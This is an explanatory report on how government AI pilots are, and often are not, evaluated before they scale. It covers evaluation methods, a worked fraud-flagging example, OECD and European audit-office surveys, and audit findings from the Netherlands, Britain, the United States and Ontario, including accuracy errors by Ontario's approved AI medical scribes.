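# Are public-sector AI pilots properly evaluated before they scale?

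## What a proper evaluation of a government AI pilot involves

In a public-sector AI pilot, a government body tries out an AI tool for a limited time, in a limited area or with a limited number of users, to decide whether to use it more widely. A tax authority might try a program that picks out claims for checking, or a ministry might give a few hundred staff an assistant that drafts letters. Evaluating a pilot means finding out whether it succeeded.

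The methods for evaluating AI pilots are older than AI. British officials take them from HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), central government's guidance on evaluation. For AI in particular, they also use Frontier Economics' *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024), which the government updated in July 2025. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, defines the main terms in a short glossary, *Program Evaluation* (2021).

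### Pilots, scaling and the tools themselves

A pilot differs from a laboratory test because it involves real cases. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system that runs on sample data in a test environment is an experiment, but it is in production once its outputs contribute to decisions about even a few clients. For example, one of forty benefit offices might run a pilot in which a program sorts its incoming claims for six months. Scaling means extending the tool to more users, cases or places, as when the other thirty-nine offices start to use the program.

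An automated decision tool is software that makes decisions about people, or gives officials a score or flag to use when they decide. A program that marks a housing benefit claim as suspicious counts even if an officer makes the final decision. The Canadian rules cover only software that replaces or assists human judgement, so they don't cover a program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age.

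A generative assistant writes or summarises text on request, as when a civil servant asks Microsoft's Copilot to draft a reply to a complaint. The Canadian guide covers some uses of an assistant and not others. Summarising a news article for colleagues is out of scope, but summarising a client's details for the officer who decides on eligibility is in scope. An AI agent carries out several steps and acts through other software, for example by opening a case, requesting a missing document and updating the record.

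### Four levels of evidence

Officials who say they tested a tool can mean very different things. The table sets out four levels of evidence, illustrated with invented findings about a tool that flags benefit claims.

| Level | Question it answers | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testing | Are the tool's outputs correct? | The tool flags 80% of the known irregular claims in old files |
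| Process evaluation | How did staff introduce and use the tool? | Officers in two offices ignored most of the flags |
| Outcome evaluation without a comparison group | Did the thing the tool was meant to improve get better? | Irregular payments fell by 10% during the pilot |
| Impact evaluation with a comparison group | How much of the improvement did the tool cause? | Irregular payments fell by 10% in the pilot offices and by 8% in similar offices without the tool |

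Technical testing happens before the tool affects a service, or separately from the service. Developers need it, but a correct output has no effect if officers do not act on it. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* therefore excludes tests against technical benchmarks from its definition of impact evaluation, but treats them as useful evidence for one. Testing on old files is also limited in fraud work because the files record only the irregularities that somebody found.

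A process evaluation examines how a pilot was delivered. According to HM Treasury, its typical questions are what worked well and less well, what officials could improve, and how the setting influenced delivery. Evaluators answer them with interviews, surveys and administrative records. A process evaluation can explain why a good tool failed in one office, but it does not measure the benefit to the public.

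An outcome evaluation measures results. GAO defines it as an assessment of how far a programme achieved its objectives. Two common kinds of evidence resemble it but are weaker. One is benefits management, in which project teams track the gains they promised. HM Treasury notes that this does not examine why a change happened or where it came from. The other is users' own estimates of how much time a tool saves them. Even if these estimates are correct, the time saved may not improve a department's work. The National Audit Office, which examines British government spending for Parliament, warns in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) that a few minutes saved on each of many tasks rarely free a usable block of time, and that speeding up one step does little for a process that still waits on approvals.

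Under GAO's definitions, only impact evaluation estimates what would have happened without the programme, which evaluators call the counterfactual. HM Treasury and the UK guidance use the term more loosely. They also count "theory-based" methods, in which evaluators collect evidence for and against each step by which a tool should produce its effect, without trying to put a precise number on that effect. One of the four invented case studies in the UK guidance concerns a chatbot on a government website. After its launch, users grew more satisfied and calls to the help centre fell, but the department had overhauled the whole website two months earlier. The evaluators conclude that the chatbot contributed, partly because satisfaction rose more sharply after its launch than after the overhaul. That inference is reasonable, but a comparison with similar users who had no chatbot would provide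 much stronger evidence.

Each level can show more about cause than the one before, and a department may need all of them. An impact evaluation that finds no effect helps little if nobody recorded whether staff used the tool. HM Treasury adds another type, value for money evaluation, which compares the benefits with the costs and depends on a sound estimate of the benefits.

### Why an impact assessment is something else

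An impact assessment is a document that forecasts a system's risks and effects, usually before the system is used. The term is easily confused with "impact evaluation", and specialists have added to the confusion. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), a study of the vocabulary by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, found that people used "algorithmic impact assessment" both for an assessment of possible effects before a system goes live and for a study of its effects on a population afterwards.

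The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an example of a forecasting assessment. It is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. The resulting score places the system on one of four levels, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. Officials who do not know the answer to a question are told to choose the option with the lowest score, so unknown risks are scored as low.

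A department can complete such a questionnaire correctly without knowing whether its tool works, because the expected performance it enters is a forecast. Forecasts are useful in evaluation when they are compared with results. HM Treasury recommends comparing a programme's actual costs and benefits with those predicted in its business case or impact assessment, which requires someone to measure them.

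### Baselines, comparison groups and random assignment

A baseline is performance measured before the tool arrived, such as the number of days a claim took or errors per thousand decisions. Evaluators have to collect it before the rollout begins, and sometimes well before, because people may change how they work once they know a tool is coming. AI makes this harder because a tool may do something nobody did before, which leaves nothing to measure, or take over work whose quality nobody scored, such as summarising documents. The UK guidance advises departments to adapt existing monitoring systems early so that they record the right data, and to focus on the few measures that matter most.

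A baseline alone does not reveal causes. Suppose that claims took 20 days before a pilot and 15 days during it. The tool may have helped, or fewer people may have applied. A comparison group consists of similar people, offices or cases without the tool, and shows what would have happened anyway. If waiting times in comparable offices fell from 20 days to 18 over the same months, the estimated effect of the tool is the difference between the two changes:

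(15 − 20) − (18 − 20) = −3 days

Evaluators call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the pilot, the pilot offices would have changed in the same way as the comparison offices. Readers also need to know what the comparison offices were doing, since "business as usual" can mean careful manual checks in one department and almost none in another.

Offices that volunteer for a pilot tend to differ from those that do not. They may have keener managers or harder cases. Random assignment deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the tool, so that the two groups are alike on average and any later difference points to the tool. It is easier with software than with a new road or hospital, because a department can control exactly who has access and when. The UK guidance describes three ways to do it:

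- randomise who gets access to the tool;
- randomise when they get it, with some users starting in the pilot and others later;
- give everyone access, but randomise who receives encouragement or training to use it.

A department with only a dozen officers can randomly choose each morning which of them use the tool, or show the tool's results for a random selection of applications, instead of assigning each officer to one group for the whole pilot. Both designs make officers switch between two ways of working, which may confuse them and distort the result.

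In a staggered rollout, a department introduces the tool in stages, and the offices still waiting serve as the comparison group. If the order is random, the rollout becomes a randomised experiment at little extra cost. Once the last office has the tool, there is no comparison group left. The guidance gives another invented example, in which a device warns family doctors when a patient with chronic lung disease is getting worse. Three hundred practices volunteer for the pilot, every practice in England has the device a year later, and evaluators arrive a year after that. By then they can only match pilot patients with similar patients elsewhere and compare how the two groups changed. Their estimate is 10% fewer hospital admissions. A randomised trial would have been technically feasible if someone had planned it from the start.

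The same methods suit generative AI assistants. In the guidance's hypothetical trial, civil servants with an assistant take 3 hours 15 minutes to write a ministerial briefing, while a randomly chosen group without it takes 4 hours 55 minutes. An expert who does not know which briefings had AI help scores the two groups at 80% and 81% for accuracy and quality. The writers record their own hours, but the comparison group and blind scoring would make the trial much better evidence than a user satisfaction survey.

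Trials of this kind have limits. Small pilots may miss real effects, especially effects on minorities within the group, and withholding a helpful tool can raise ethical objections. The tool may also change during the trial or soon after it, so the guidance asks evaluators to name the AI model the department used and to be open about whether the findings will hold at scale. The 2026 edition of HM Treasury's Magenta Book encourages small trials to refine a tool, which it calls "Test and Learn", but adds that they do not replace a robust evaluation of the finished design. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) reports that the new edition also recommends registering the evaluation protocol in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering measure afterwards.

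### Stop, scale or redesign

Evaluation of a pilot has a practical purpose. The Evaluation Task Force (2026), a joint unit of the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, describes its task as informing decisions on whether programmes "should be continued, expanded, modified or stopped". For AI pilots, the National Audit Office turned this purpose into questions in May 2026. It wrote them for audit and risk committees, the bodies that oversee controls inside each department:

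- Does the organisation know which kinds of AI it is piloting, and why?
- Does the pilot manage the risks around data quality, security, bias and accountability?
- Is it clear how evidence will lead to a decision to stop, scale or redesign?
- Is it clear how the organisation scores and measures success?

The auditors advise departments to begin with small, clearly defined, low-risk uses and to expect some failures. They list "pilots drifting into live use without proper controls" among the main pitfalls. Their questions about scaling cover matters that a pilot can easily miss, such as whether old computer systems can cope and what happens to surrounding work outside the trial. In *Governing AI in a fast changing world* (2026), Yvonne Gallagher, who directs the National Audit Office's digital insights team, asks whether a department has clear criteria for when to stop, scale up or redesign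 a pilot.

Neither text supplies the criteria. They depend on the tool, and a department has to set its own thresholds before it sees the results.

### A worked example: flagging benefit claims

Suppose a department receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2%, or 2,000, are irregular. It pilots a tool that catches 80% of the irregular claims and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The tool flags 1,600 irregular claims and 4,900 proper ones (5% of 98,000), so about 25% of its 6,500 flags are correct. It misses the other 400 irregular claims.

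The low share of correct flags follows from the rarity of irregular claims. If *p* is the share of claims that are irregular, *s* the share of those that the tool catches and *f* the share of proper claims that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In a district where 10% of claims were irregular, 64% of the same tool's flags would be correct. A department that pilots a tool where fraud is common should therefore expect a smaller share of its flags to be correct when it extends the tool to everyone. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide, because the tool classifies 94.7% of all claims correctly, while a program that never flagged anybody would classify 98% correctly.

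The tool's contribution is less than 1,600, because officers were already checking claims. If they found 900 irregular claims by checking 6,500 that they chose in their usual way, the tool adds 700. Comparing the tool with random selection would overstate its contribution, since 6,500 claims drawn at random would contain about 130 irregular ones and the tool would appear to add 1,470. Evaluators also have to measure the 900. Last year's records would give a baseline, but a random half of the offices working in the old way during the same months would give a better one, because the claims may have changed since last year.

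The tool also flags 4,900 people with proper claims. The old method needlessly troubled 5,600 in this example, so the tool does slightly better by a simple count, but that count ignores what happens after a flag. If officers used to glance at a file and the department now stops payment until the claimant sends documents, the harm per person is far greater. At the British Child Benefit rate for a first child, £27.05 a week, a four-week stop would withhold about £530,000 from 4,900 families who were entitled to it. The families might get that money back, but not the time they spent on letters and calls or the cost of a missed rent payment.

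The department could use these figures to set its criteria in advance. It might scale the tool if the tool found at least 500 more irregular claims than officers did from the same number of checks, and no payment was stopped before a human review. It might redesign the tool if it found the extra claims but most of the wrong flags were for one group of claimants, and stop if the gain was worth less than the cost of the checks.

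Wrong flags are hard to count in practice. In a hypothetical trial of a similar tool, which looks for fraud in grant applications, the UK guidance uses successful appeals as a proxy for them. Officers with the tool reject 10% of about 20,000 applications and officers without it reject 5%, while the share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups. The guidance concludes that the extra rejections did not come at the expense of legitimate applicants. That conclusion is too generous, because an equal share of twice as many rejections means twice as many people wrongly turned away. Some of those people also never appeal, as the guidance acknowledges in a note.

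To judge any claim that a pilot worked, readers need to know what the department measured, what it compared the results with, and whether it had those results before it decided to expand.

In 2024, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit, piloted a data match that flagged claimants who seemed to have left the country. The Home Office compared a random sample of 200,000 claimants with airline records, and HMRC opened enquiries into 3,656 of them. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that 61% of these enquiries ended in a finding of ineligibility, which HMRC compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. Those checks covered different people, so the figures suggest that the flags were well targeted but do not show how many of the same cases HMRC would have found anyway. HMRC also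 ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC secured funding for the rollout at that autumn's Budget based on interim results, but in April 2025, before the rollout began in August, it presented the full results to the board that oversees such data sharing.

By then the intervention differed from the one HMRC had piloted. In the pilot, experienced staff first looked for signs of continuing employment in Britain, and this check removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. HMRC moved the check to the end of the process because it had only temporary staff available. It also sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The matching now went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only afterwards. The auditors estimate that 38%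 of the matches HMRC investigated proved ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot on the same measure. They caution that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the drop to its later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

HMRC stopped payments as soon as it opened each of the 23,794 enquiries. It estimates that the enquiries saved £60 million gross, compared with the £128 million it first assumed for the year. It could not tell the auditors how long, on average, eligible families waited for their payments to resume.

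## How many governments measure results, according to international surveys

In two international surveys published in 2026, most governments said they do not measure the results of their AI projects. The answers describe each government as a whole, so neither survey gives the share of pilots evaluated.

### The OECD survey

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, regularly surveys governments about digital technology. Its latest results on AI appear in *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a chapter of the *Digital Government Outlook 2026*. Officials in 36 member countries answered for their central or federal governments, and their answers cover 2023 and 2024. The United States and Germany, the largest economies in the OECD and the European Union respectively, did not take part.

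Officials in 35 of the 36 countries reported using AI in at least one area of government, most often internal processes (31 countries) and public services (27). Only ten countries, or 28%, reported any study of the financial or non-financial impact of a specific AI use. The question covered both "prospective" and "retrospective" studies, so a government could answer yes if it had only forecast what a chatbot would save and never measured the result.

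The figure of ten may be slightly too high. The country table in the annex marks only nine: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, Japan and Switzerland. The table also covers three broader kinds of study. Four countries had examined the impact of AI across one sector of government, six its impact across the whole government, and six the wider social and economic effects of government AI. Of the 36 countries, 20 had done at least one of the four kinds of study. That count gives a more favourable picture, but a department can seldom learn from a study of AI across a whole government whether a particular tool worked.

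Officials also seem to have interpreted the categories differently. Britain answered no for specific uses and yes for AI across government, perhaps because its best-known study examined a trial of Microsoft Copilot in many departments at once. Canada answered no to all four questions, although its departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. Canadian officials apparently did not count it as a study of impact, but officials elsewhere may have counted something similar.

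Half of the 36 countries said they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency gains or cost savings, but only ten have studied a specific use. The OECD describes this as a mismatch and questions what evidence these governments use. At least eight of the 18 countries that cite such evidence have not done such a study. They may rely on a supplier's figures, a business case or another country's trial. This material can justify starting a pilot, but it cannot show how the tool performed in the department that tried it.

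Some governments publish impressive results without reporting a study behind them. Among the OECD's examples of successful AI are three from countries that reported no impact study of a specific use:

- In Korea, a tool that drafts procurement documents cut preparation time by 70%.
- In Iceland, the chatbot Askur handles 90% of citizens' correspondence with the central government portal.
- In Brazil, which is a candidate for OECD membership and not one of the 36, a system that checks public purchasing for signs of fraud helped to shorten audits from 400 days to 8.

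These figures may be accurate, since departments can take them from routine records, but they are hard to interpret. The Korean figure compares the tool with "traditional approaches", without details of the method. The Icelandic figure measures how many messages the chatbot handled, not how many people got a correct answer.

### Checks before and after deployment

In the same survey, 14 of the 36 countries (39%) require a risk assessment before deploying an AI system, 12 have internal committees that review AI use, and 11 (31%) audit systems after deployment. The OECD suggests that checks before deployment are more common because departments can add them to existing approval and purchasing procedures.

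Even these numbers may be too high. The annex heading for the 14 countries reads "tools and/or requirements", so some of them may offer a risk assessment without requiring one. The OECD counts Türkiye among the 11 countries that audit AI systems, but it describes an auditing mechanism that the Turkish government aims to establish.

Seven countries have both kinds of check, and 18 have neither. Of the seven, Australia, France and Switzerland also reported a study of a specific AI use, while Chile, Korea, the Netherlands and Norway did not. Denmark, Hungary and Israel reported such a study but neither kind of check. A government that controls risks does not necessarily measure benefits, or vice versa. For example, an audit might confirm that a tool for processing welfare claims complies with data protection law without examining whether claims now take less time.

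### The European audit offices' questionnaire

The second survey is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI), an association of national audit offices. Israel's audit office led the work with those of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Between May 2024 and December 2025, they used a shared list of 92 questions to examine how well prepared their governments were for AI. Each percentage describes a very small group, because only 12 offices took part and not all of them obtained an answer to every question.

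The offices asked whether each government had mechanisms to monitor and evaluate the impact and effectiveness of its AI projects. Of the governments that answered, 44% had them and 56% did not. These percentages fit nine answers, with four yes and five no. The chapter lists six responses beside them, but six responses can't produce 44%, so that total probably belongs to the next question.

The offices also asked whether AI had raised productivity. Of nine governments, seven (78%) reported gains, one reported none and one reported gains only in some ministries. If the same nine governments answered both questions, at least three reported gains but had no mechanism for evaluating AI projects. Their claims may be true but are probably based on impressions or on information from suppliers or project teams.

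The audit offices' list included questions on how often governments evaluate AI projects and by what percentage productivity had risen, but the published chapter contains no answers to either. Among the governments that described their gains, three quarters mentioned saved time or a lighter workload, 62% mentioned better work or decisions, 62% better services and 50% lower costs. The chapter puts the number of responses at nine, but the percentages fit eight, which would be the seven governments that reported gains and the one that reported partial gains. The only sum of money in the chapter is a saving of €20.4 million that one government reported for 2022 and expected to grow to €60 million in 2024.

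Six governments described the indicators they use to judge whether an AI project is effective. The audit offices sorted the answers into eight groups, and a government could appear in more than one group.

| What the indicators measure | Share | Governments, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity, workload and use of resources | 83% | 5 |
| Usage and adoption | 50% | 3 |
| User experience and satisfaction | 33% | 2 |
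| Service quality and timeliness | 33% | 2 |
| Accuracy and model performance | 33% | 2 |
| Operational and technical readiness | 33% | 2 |
| Delivery, schedule and lasting effect | 17% | 1 |
| Security | 17% | 1 |

The table is a weak guide to what European governments measure in general, though it does show that these six thought of efficiency first. With so few answers, one more government mentioning security would have doubled security's share. The question was also open-ended, so a government that did not mention accuracy may still test for it.

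That preference matters because efficiency measures can improve while a service gets worse. If officers close claims faster by accepting a tool's flags without checking them, they may also wrongly stop more payments. A department that tracks only productivity would record this as a success. Usage figures have a similar weakness, since staff may use a tool because a manager told them to.

The gap between 28% and 44% may have more to do with which countries took part in each survey than with any real disagreement. Nine of the twelve countries in the audit are among the 36 OECD members surveyed, and four of those nine (Estonia, France, Israel and Switzerland) had studied a specific AI use, which is also 44%. The match may be a coincidence, because the two questions differ and EUROSAI does not name the governments behind each answer.

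### What the surveys cannot show

Both surveys count countries. In the OECD survey, one study of one AI use anywhere in central government was enough for a yes. Suppose that each of the 36 governments had run 50 pilots, or 1,800 in total. If ten governments had each studied one pilot, the survey would show 28%, but the share of pilots studied would be

10 / 1,800 = 0.6%

If the ten governments that answered yes had studied all of their pilots, the survey figure would still be 28%, and the share of pilots studied would also be 28%. That share could be higher only if those ten ran more than their share of the world's pilots, or if other governments had studies that they failed to report. Estonia, which answered yes, has almost 170 AI uses on its central list, and studying any one of them would have been enough for a yes.

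The surveys may also have missed some evaluations. The officials who answered may not have known of every study in every agency, especially since only 13 of the 36 governments keep a central list of AI uses. In the European audit, only five of ten governments had conducted a national survey of where their ministries use AI. Neither survey covers cities, regions or hospitals in detail, though these also run pilots. Even so, the share of pilots evaluated is probably well below 28%, because a government's yes can cover dozens of pilots that nobody studied, and counting a missed study would raise the total only a little.

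The answers also don't show how good the evaluations were or when they took place. A randomised trial and a spreadsheet of expected savings both count as impact studies in the OECD survey, and the European question about "mechanisms" does not specify a baseline or a comparison group. Neither survey included a question on whether the results arrived before the decision to extend the tool, so a government that evaluated a chatbot two years after its national launch could answer yes to both.

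For the same reason, the surveys cannot show what happens to pilots that nobody evaluates. The OECD argues that poor measurement contributes to "a proliferation of pilots with little potential to scale". This is plausible, since a department without results has little evidence to show a finance ministry. But the OECD chapter gives no figures for how many pilots there were or how many ended. Departments may also expand tools before they have full results, as HMRC did with its travel-data checks.

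The OECD survey answers only run to the end of 2024, so they miss two years of rapid change. In late 2025, for example, Australia made an impact assessment compulsory for certain AI uses and told agencies to monitor their systems. The OECD is now preparing a practical guide to measuring the impact of government AI.

### Do governments evaluate AI less than other programmes?

The OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale* (2026), another chapter of the same *Outlook*, allows a rough comparison between AI and digital projects of all kinds. Evaluation of digital projects in general also tended to be sporadic, happening when an audit, an external review or the terms of a particular project called for it. Of the 36 governments, 31 monitor the progress of digital projects centrally, but mostly by checking whether teams met milestones and kept to budgets. Sixteen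 had a common method for evaluating digital projects. Only nine (25%) had carried out a cost-benefit analysis of completed projects, compared with 27% of countries in 2023.

The OECD's question about digital projects, where the rate was 25%, was stricter than its question about AI, where the rate was 28%. For digital projects, it asked whether the leading digital government institution had conducted "any ex-post cost-benefit analysis", so forecasts and studies by other ministries did not count. For AI, a forecast was enough, and any part of central government could have produced it. The slightly higher rate for AI therefore does not mean that governments evaluate AI more often.

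British figures on other programmes are more informative because reviewers examined individual projects. The National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021) drew on a December 2019 review by the Prime Minister's Implementation Unit, which covered the government's 108 most complex and strategically significant projects. Only nine, representing 8% of £432 billion in spending, had robust evaluation plans. Another 77, with 64% of the spending, had no evaluation arrangements. The remaining 22 had arrangements that reviewers did not consider robust. The government had no data on how much it evaluated everyday activities outside such projects.

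Coverage has improved since then. The Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) assessed the evaluation plans of 227 major projects costing £834 billion in total. It judged a plan robust if its methods suited the project and the questions the evaluation was meant to answer. About a third of the projects had robust plans, with large differences between types of project.

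| Type of project | Projects | Any evaluation plan | Robust evaluation plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and construction | 68 | 84% | 68% |
| Transformation and service delivery | 89 | 60% | 27% |
| Information and communications technology | 26 | 69% | 23% |
| Military capability | 44 | 36% | 2% |
| All major projects | 227 | 63% | 34% |

The 2019 review concerned plans for impact evaluation, so its 8% figure is most comparable to the 31% of projects in the newer review that had a robust impact evaluation plan. That is a substantial increase in about five years, but part of it may reflect better paperwork. In the first phase of the newer review, in 2023, only 104 of 244 projects shared evaluation plans, and 53 had a robust plan for an impact evaluation, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Annex*. In the second phase, senior officials wrote to new projects and to those without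 a robust plan, and gave them two deadlines for sending one in.

These figures also count plans, and a project with an excellent plan may abandon it, start collecting data too late or never publish the results. A "robust" plan may not include a comparison group, because the reviewers accepted theory-based methods where they suited the project. Plans for measuring value for money were the weakest, and only 17% of projects had a robust one.

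The British review has no separate category for AI. In the nearest one, information and communications technology, about six of 26 projects had robust evaluation plans. The share was almost three times as high for infrastructure projects, even though random assignment is easier with software. The reviewers' requirements varied by project, so the two rates do not reflect a single standard of rigour. Even so, the contrast suggests that technical difficulty is not the main reason digital projects lack a good evaluation.

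Small AI pilots may be evaluated less well than these large projects. Projects usually enter the major projects portfolio because they need new legislation or Treasury approval, and they face outside scrutiny as a result. Buying a few hundred licences for a writing assistant would rarely meet that threshold. The Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026) describes stricter requirements for major projects but gives no new figure for evaluation coverage. The task force plans to publish its next full assessment by March 2028.

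On the available figures, governments neglect evaluation about as much for AI as for other digital projects. No survey has applied the same test to AI pilots and to comparable projects without AI, so a moderate difference in either direction can't be ruled out.

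## What audit offices found when they examined AI projects

International surveys record what governments report about themselves, but auditors can examine the projects directly because they have access to files, staff and test results. Between 2022 and 2026, audit offices in the Netherlands, Britain, the United States and the Canadian province of Ontario published reports on government AI. They described some tools whose results nobody knew, and others that lacked a risk assessment or a security report. These problems are different, because a tool can work well or badly whether or not its paperwork is complete.

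### How an audit works

Auditors begin with criteria, the standards they expect an organisation to meet. They gather evidence from files, interviews and data, compare it with the criteria and publish their conclusions, often with the organisation's replies.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) followed this pattern. The auditors drew up nine criteria from laws, policies, research and good practice, and senior managers at the ministry in charge of government AI acknowledged that they were suitable. Between January and November 2025, the auditors interviewed officials, read strategies, security assessments and suppliers' bids, and examined usage statistics. They also checked a selection of AI projects from the previous five years, including pilots, against the province's rules on AI.

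An audit's criteria limit what it can find. Only one of the nine criteria in Ontario's audit dealt with measuring success, and it called for performance indicators and targets for the adoption of AI. The others covered strategy, governance, the choice of tools, security, privacy, skills and training. A ministry could have met all nine without knowing whether any tool had improved a service.

Auditors sometimes test a tool themselves. In Ontario, they instead reviewed a test of note-taking software that the province's purchasing agency had already run.

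Some audit office reports resemble surveys. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations to list their AI systems and answer questions about each one. It did not verify the answers and, as in all its short "focus" investigations, made no judgements or recommendations. In Britain, the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) drew on a survey of 87 government bodies. Unlike the OECD's survey, these reports contain figures for individual organisations or systems.

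### Why the findings are not rates

Auditors usually choose cases that matter rather than a representative sample. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2022) covers nine algorithms, chosen by risk analysis, from nine organisations. Six failed the Court's basic requirements, but this does not mean that two thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail.

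An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a government has 500 algorithms, 50 of which are high-risk. Half of the high-risk ones would fail an audit, and so would a tenth of the others:

(50 × 0.5) + (450 × 0.1) = 25 + 45 = 70 failures, or 14% of 500

Auditors who examined only high-risk algorithms would find a failure rate of about 50%. Such a sample could also understate the overall failure rate, if the riskiest systems had already received the most attention from managers and lawyers. The Court's sample was also small. Even if it had drawn its nine algorithms at random, its result would have been compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%.

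The same caution applies to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), which covers responsible AI at the US Department of Defense. GAO selected ten parts of the department and asked each about one use of AI. The department had reported 378 uses by February 2026, so the ten are less than 3% of those reported. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that GAO cautioned that the sample cannot show how widely its findings apply.

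Auditors' topics also depend on outside requests and their own priorities. A Senate committee asked for the Pentagon review, and the twelve offices in the EUROSAI audit voted on which subjects to examine.

The Dutch count of 2024 is less selective. The Court chose the 70 organisations for their impact on citizens and businesses, and all of them responded. The percentages therefore cover every AI system these organisations reported, whether or not it seemed risky. They exclude military and national security systems and officials' private use of AI tools, and they may not apply to cities or smaller agencies.

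### Systems whose results nobody knew

The 70 organisations reported 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments still under way, 141 had ended, and five had an unknown status. The experiments ranged from early attempts to advanced projects, so some were probably laboratory tests rather than pilots with real cases.

For each system, the Court asked whether it performed as expected. "Not known" in the table means that the organisation itself could not tell.

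| Status | Systems | As expected or better | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 120 | at least 58% | 35% |
| Running experiment | 167 | at least 22% | 72% |
| Ended | 141 | 58% | 17% |

The 42 systems in use with unknown results are the most troubling, because their owners were already past the experimental stage. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) gives one possible reason the results were unknown: organisations had not set goals in advance. Without a goal, even good records cannot show whether a tool succeeded. Some of the 42 may also have been too new to judge.

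The organisations may not have evaluated all of the other 65%, because the Court did not ask for proof. A manager could answer "as expected" after carefully comparing the system with old working methods, or after hearing that colleagues liked the software. The share of systems with a measured result is therefore probably lower than 65%, and the share with an impact evaluation is probably lower still.

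The figure of 72% for running experiments is less damning, because nobody can know the result of an experiment that has just begun. It does show how many decisions were still to come. The Dutch food safety authority, for example, was trying to predict fraudulent manure shipments, and the prison service was testing a robot dog for cell inspections. Of the 73 generative AI systems in the count, 48 were still experiments and only eight were in use.

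Organisations said that 82 of the 141 systems they ended, most of them experiments, had performed as well as expected or better, so performance was only weakly linked to whether a system survived. Some organisations lacked the staff to develop a tool further. Others stopped because a model predicted poorly or because their lawyers advised against it. A few told the Court that they did not mind, since an experiment teaches them something even when its results disappoint. That is a fair reason to experiment, but only if somebody records what was learned.

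The cabinet replied in general terms that it wanted more consistency in how organisations assess risks, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024). The Court had made no recommendations for the cabinet to accept or reject. Members of parliament followed up with written questions, which the state secretary for the interior answered in November 2024, as the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024) records.

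Ontario had a similar gap between approving performance indicators and measuring them. Its ministries describe each proposed AI project in a workbook, and a steering committee reviews the risks and proposed indicators before endorsing the project. The official process then calls for tracking, but the Auditor General of Ontario found that the ministry had not yet decided who would do it, under what guidelines or by when.

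The auditors' list of major systems includes a pilot of Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Excel. The pilot began in October 2024, and the government scheduled a wide release for December 2025. The audit report contains no results from the pilot.

The audit report does contain figures for Copilot Chat, a separate chatbot that all Ontario government staff could use. The ministry tracked usage but had set no target. Between April and August 2025, Copilot Chat accounted for about 6% of staff use of popular generative AI websites, and unapproved sites accounted for the rest. The auditors recommended targets for adoption, monthly reports to management and steps to increase use. The ministry agreed and said it had since created indicators and that about 23,000 people now used the tool each month.

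Usage is a reasonable measure of security here, because Copilot Chat protects data that other sites might keep, but it is a poor measure of benefit. The auditors noted that indicators can also show whether AI reduces the time a task takes. Their recommendation covers only adoption, however, so the ministry could follow it completely without learning whether the chatbot saves anyone time.

### Ontario's note-taking tools for doctors

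The most striking case in the Ontario audit involved AI scribes, which officials had tested. These tools record a conversation between a patient and a doctor and turn it into a structured medical note. The Ministry of Health started a programme to bring them to doctors, nurse practitioners and therapists, and paid part of the cost. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, drew up a list of approved suppliers, which took effect in April 2025. Health providers can choose whether to buy from the list.

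Supply Ontario designed the competition with advice from the health ministry and two health organisations, OntarioMD and Ontario Health. In the first stage, suppliers declared that their tools met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes and having security controls. Those that did so went on to a second stage, where evaluators scored them.

The second stage included an accuracy test. Supply Ontario gave all bidders the same two simulated recordings of medical conversations. They ran the recordings through their software and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from the two health organisations compared with the recordings.

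The notes of all 20 suppliers that won approval contained errors:

- Nine tools invented content. Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and one kind of false statement was that the doctor had found "no masses".
- Twelve tools recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen tools missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of them did so in both.

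The suppliers may even have had an advantage. They produced the notes unobserved on their own premises and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited them. A supplier could have processed the same recording several times and sent the best result. The auditors did not allege that any had, but they recommended live demonstrations in future.

These errors had little influence on who won approval, because accuracy was worth only 20 of 530 points.

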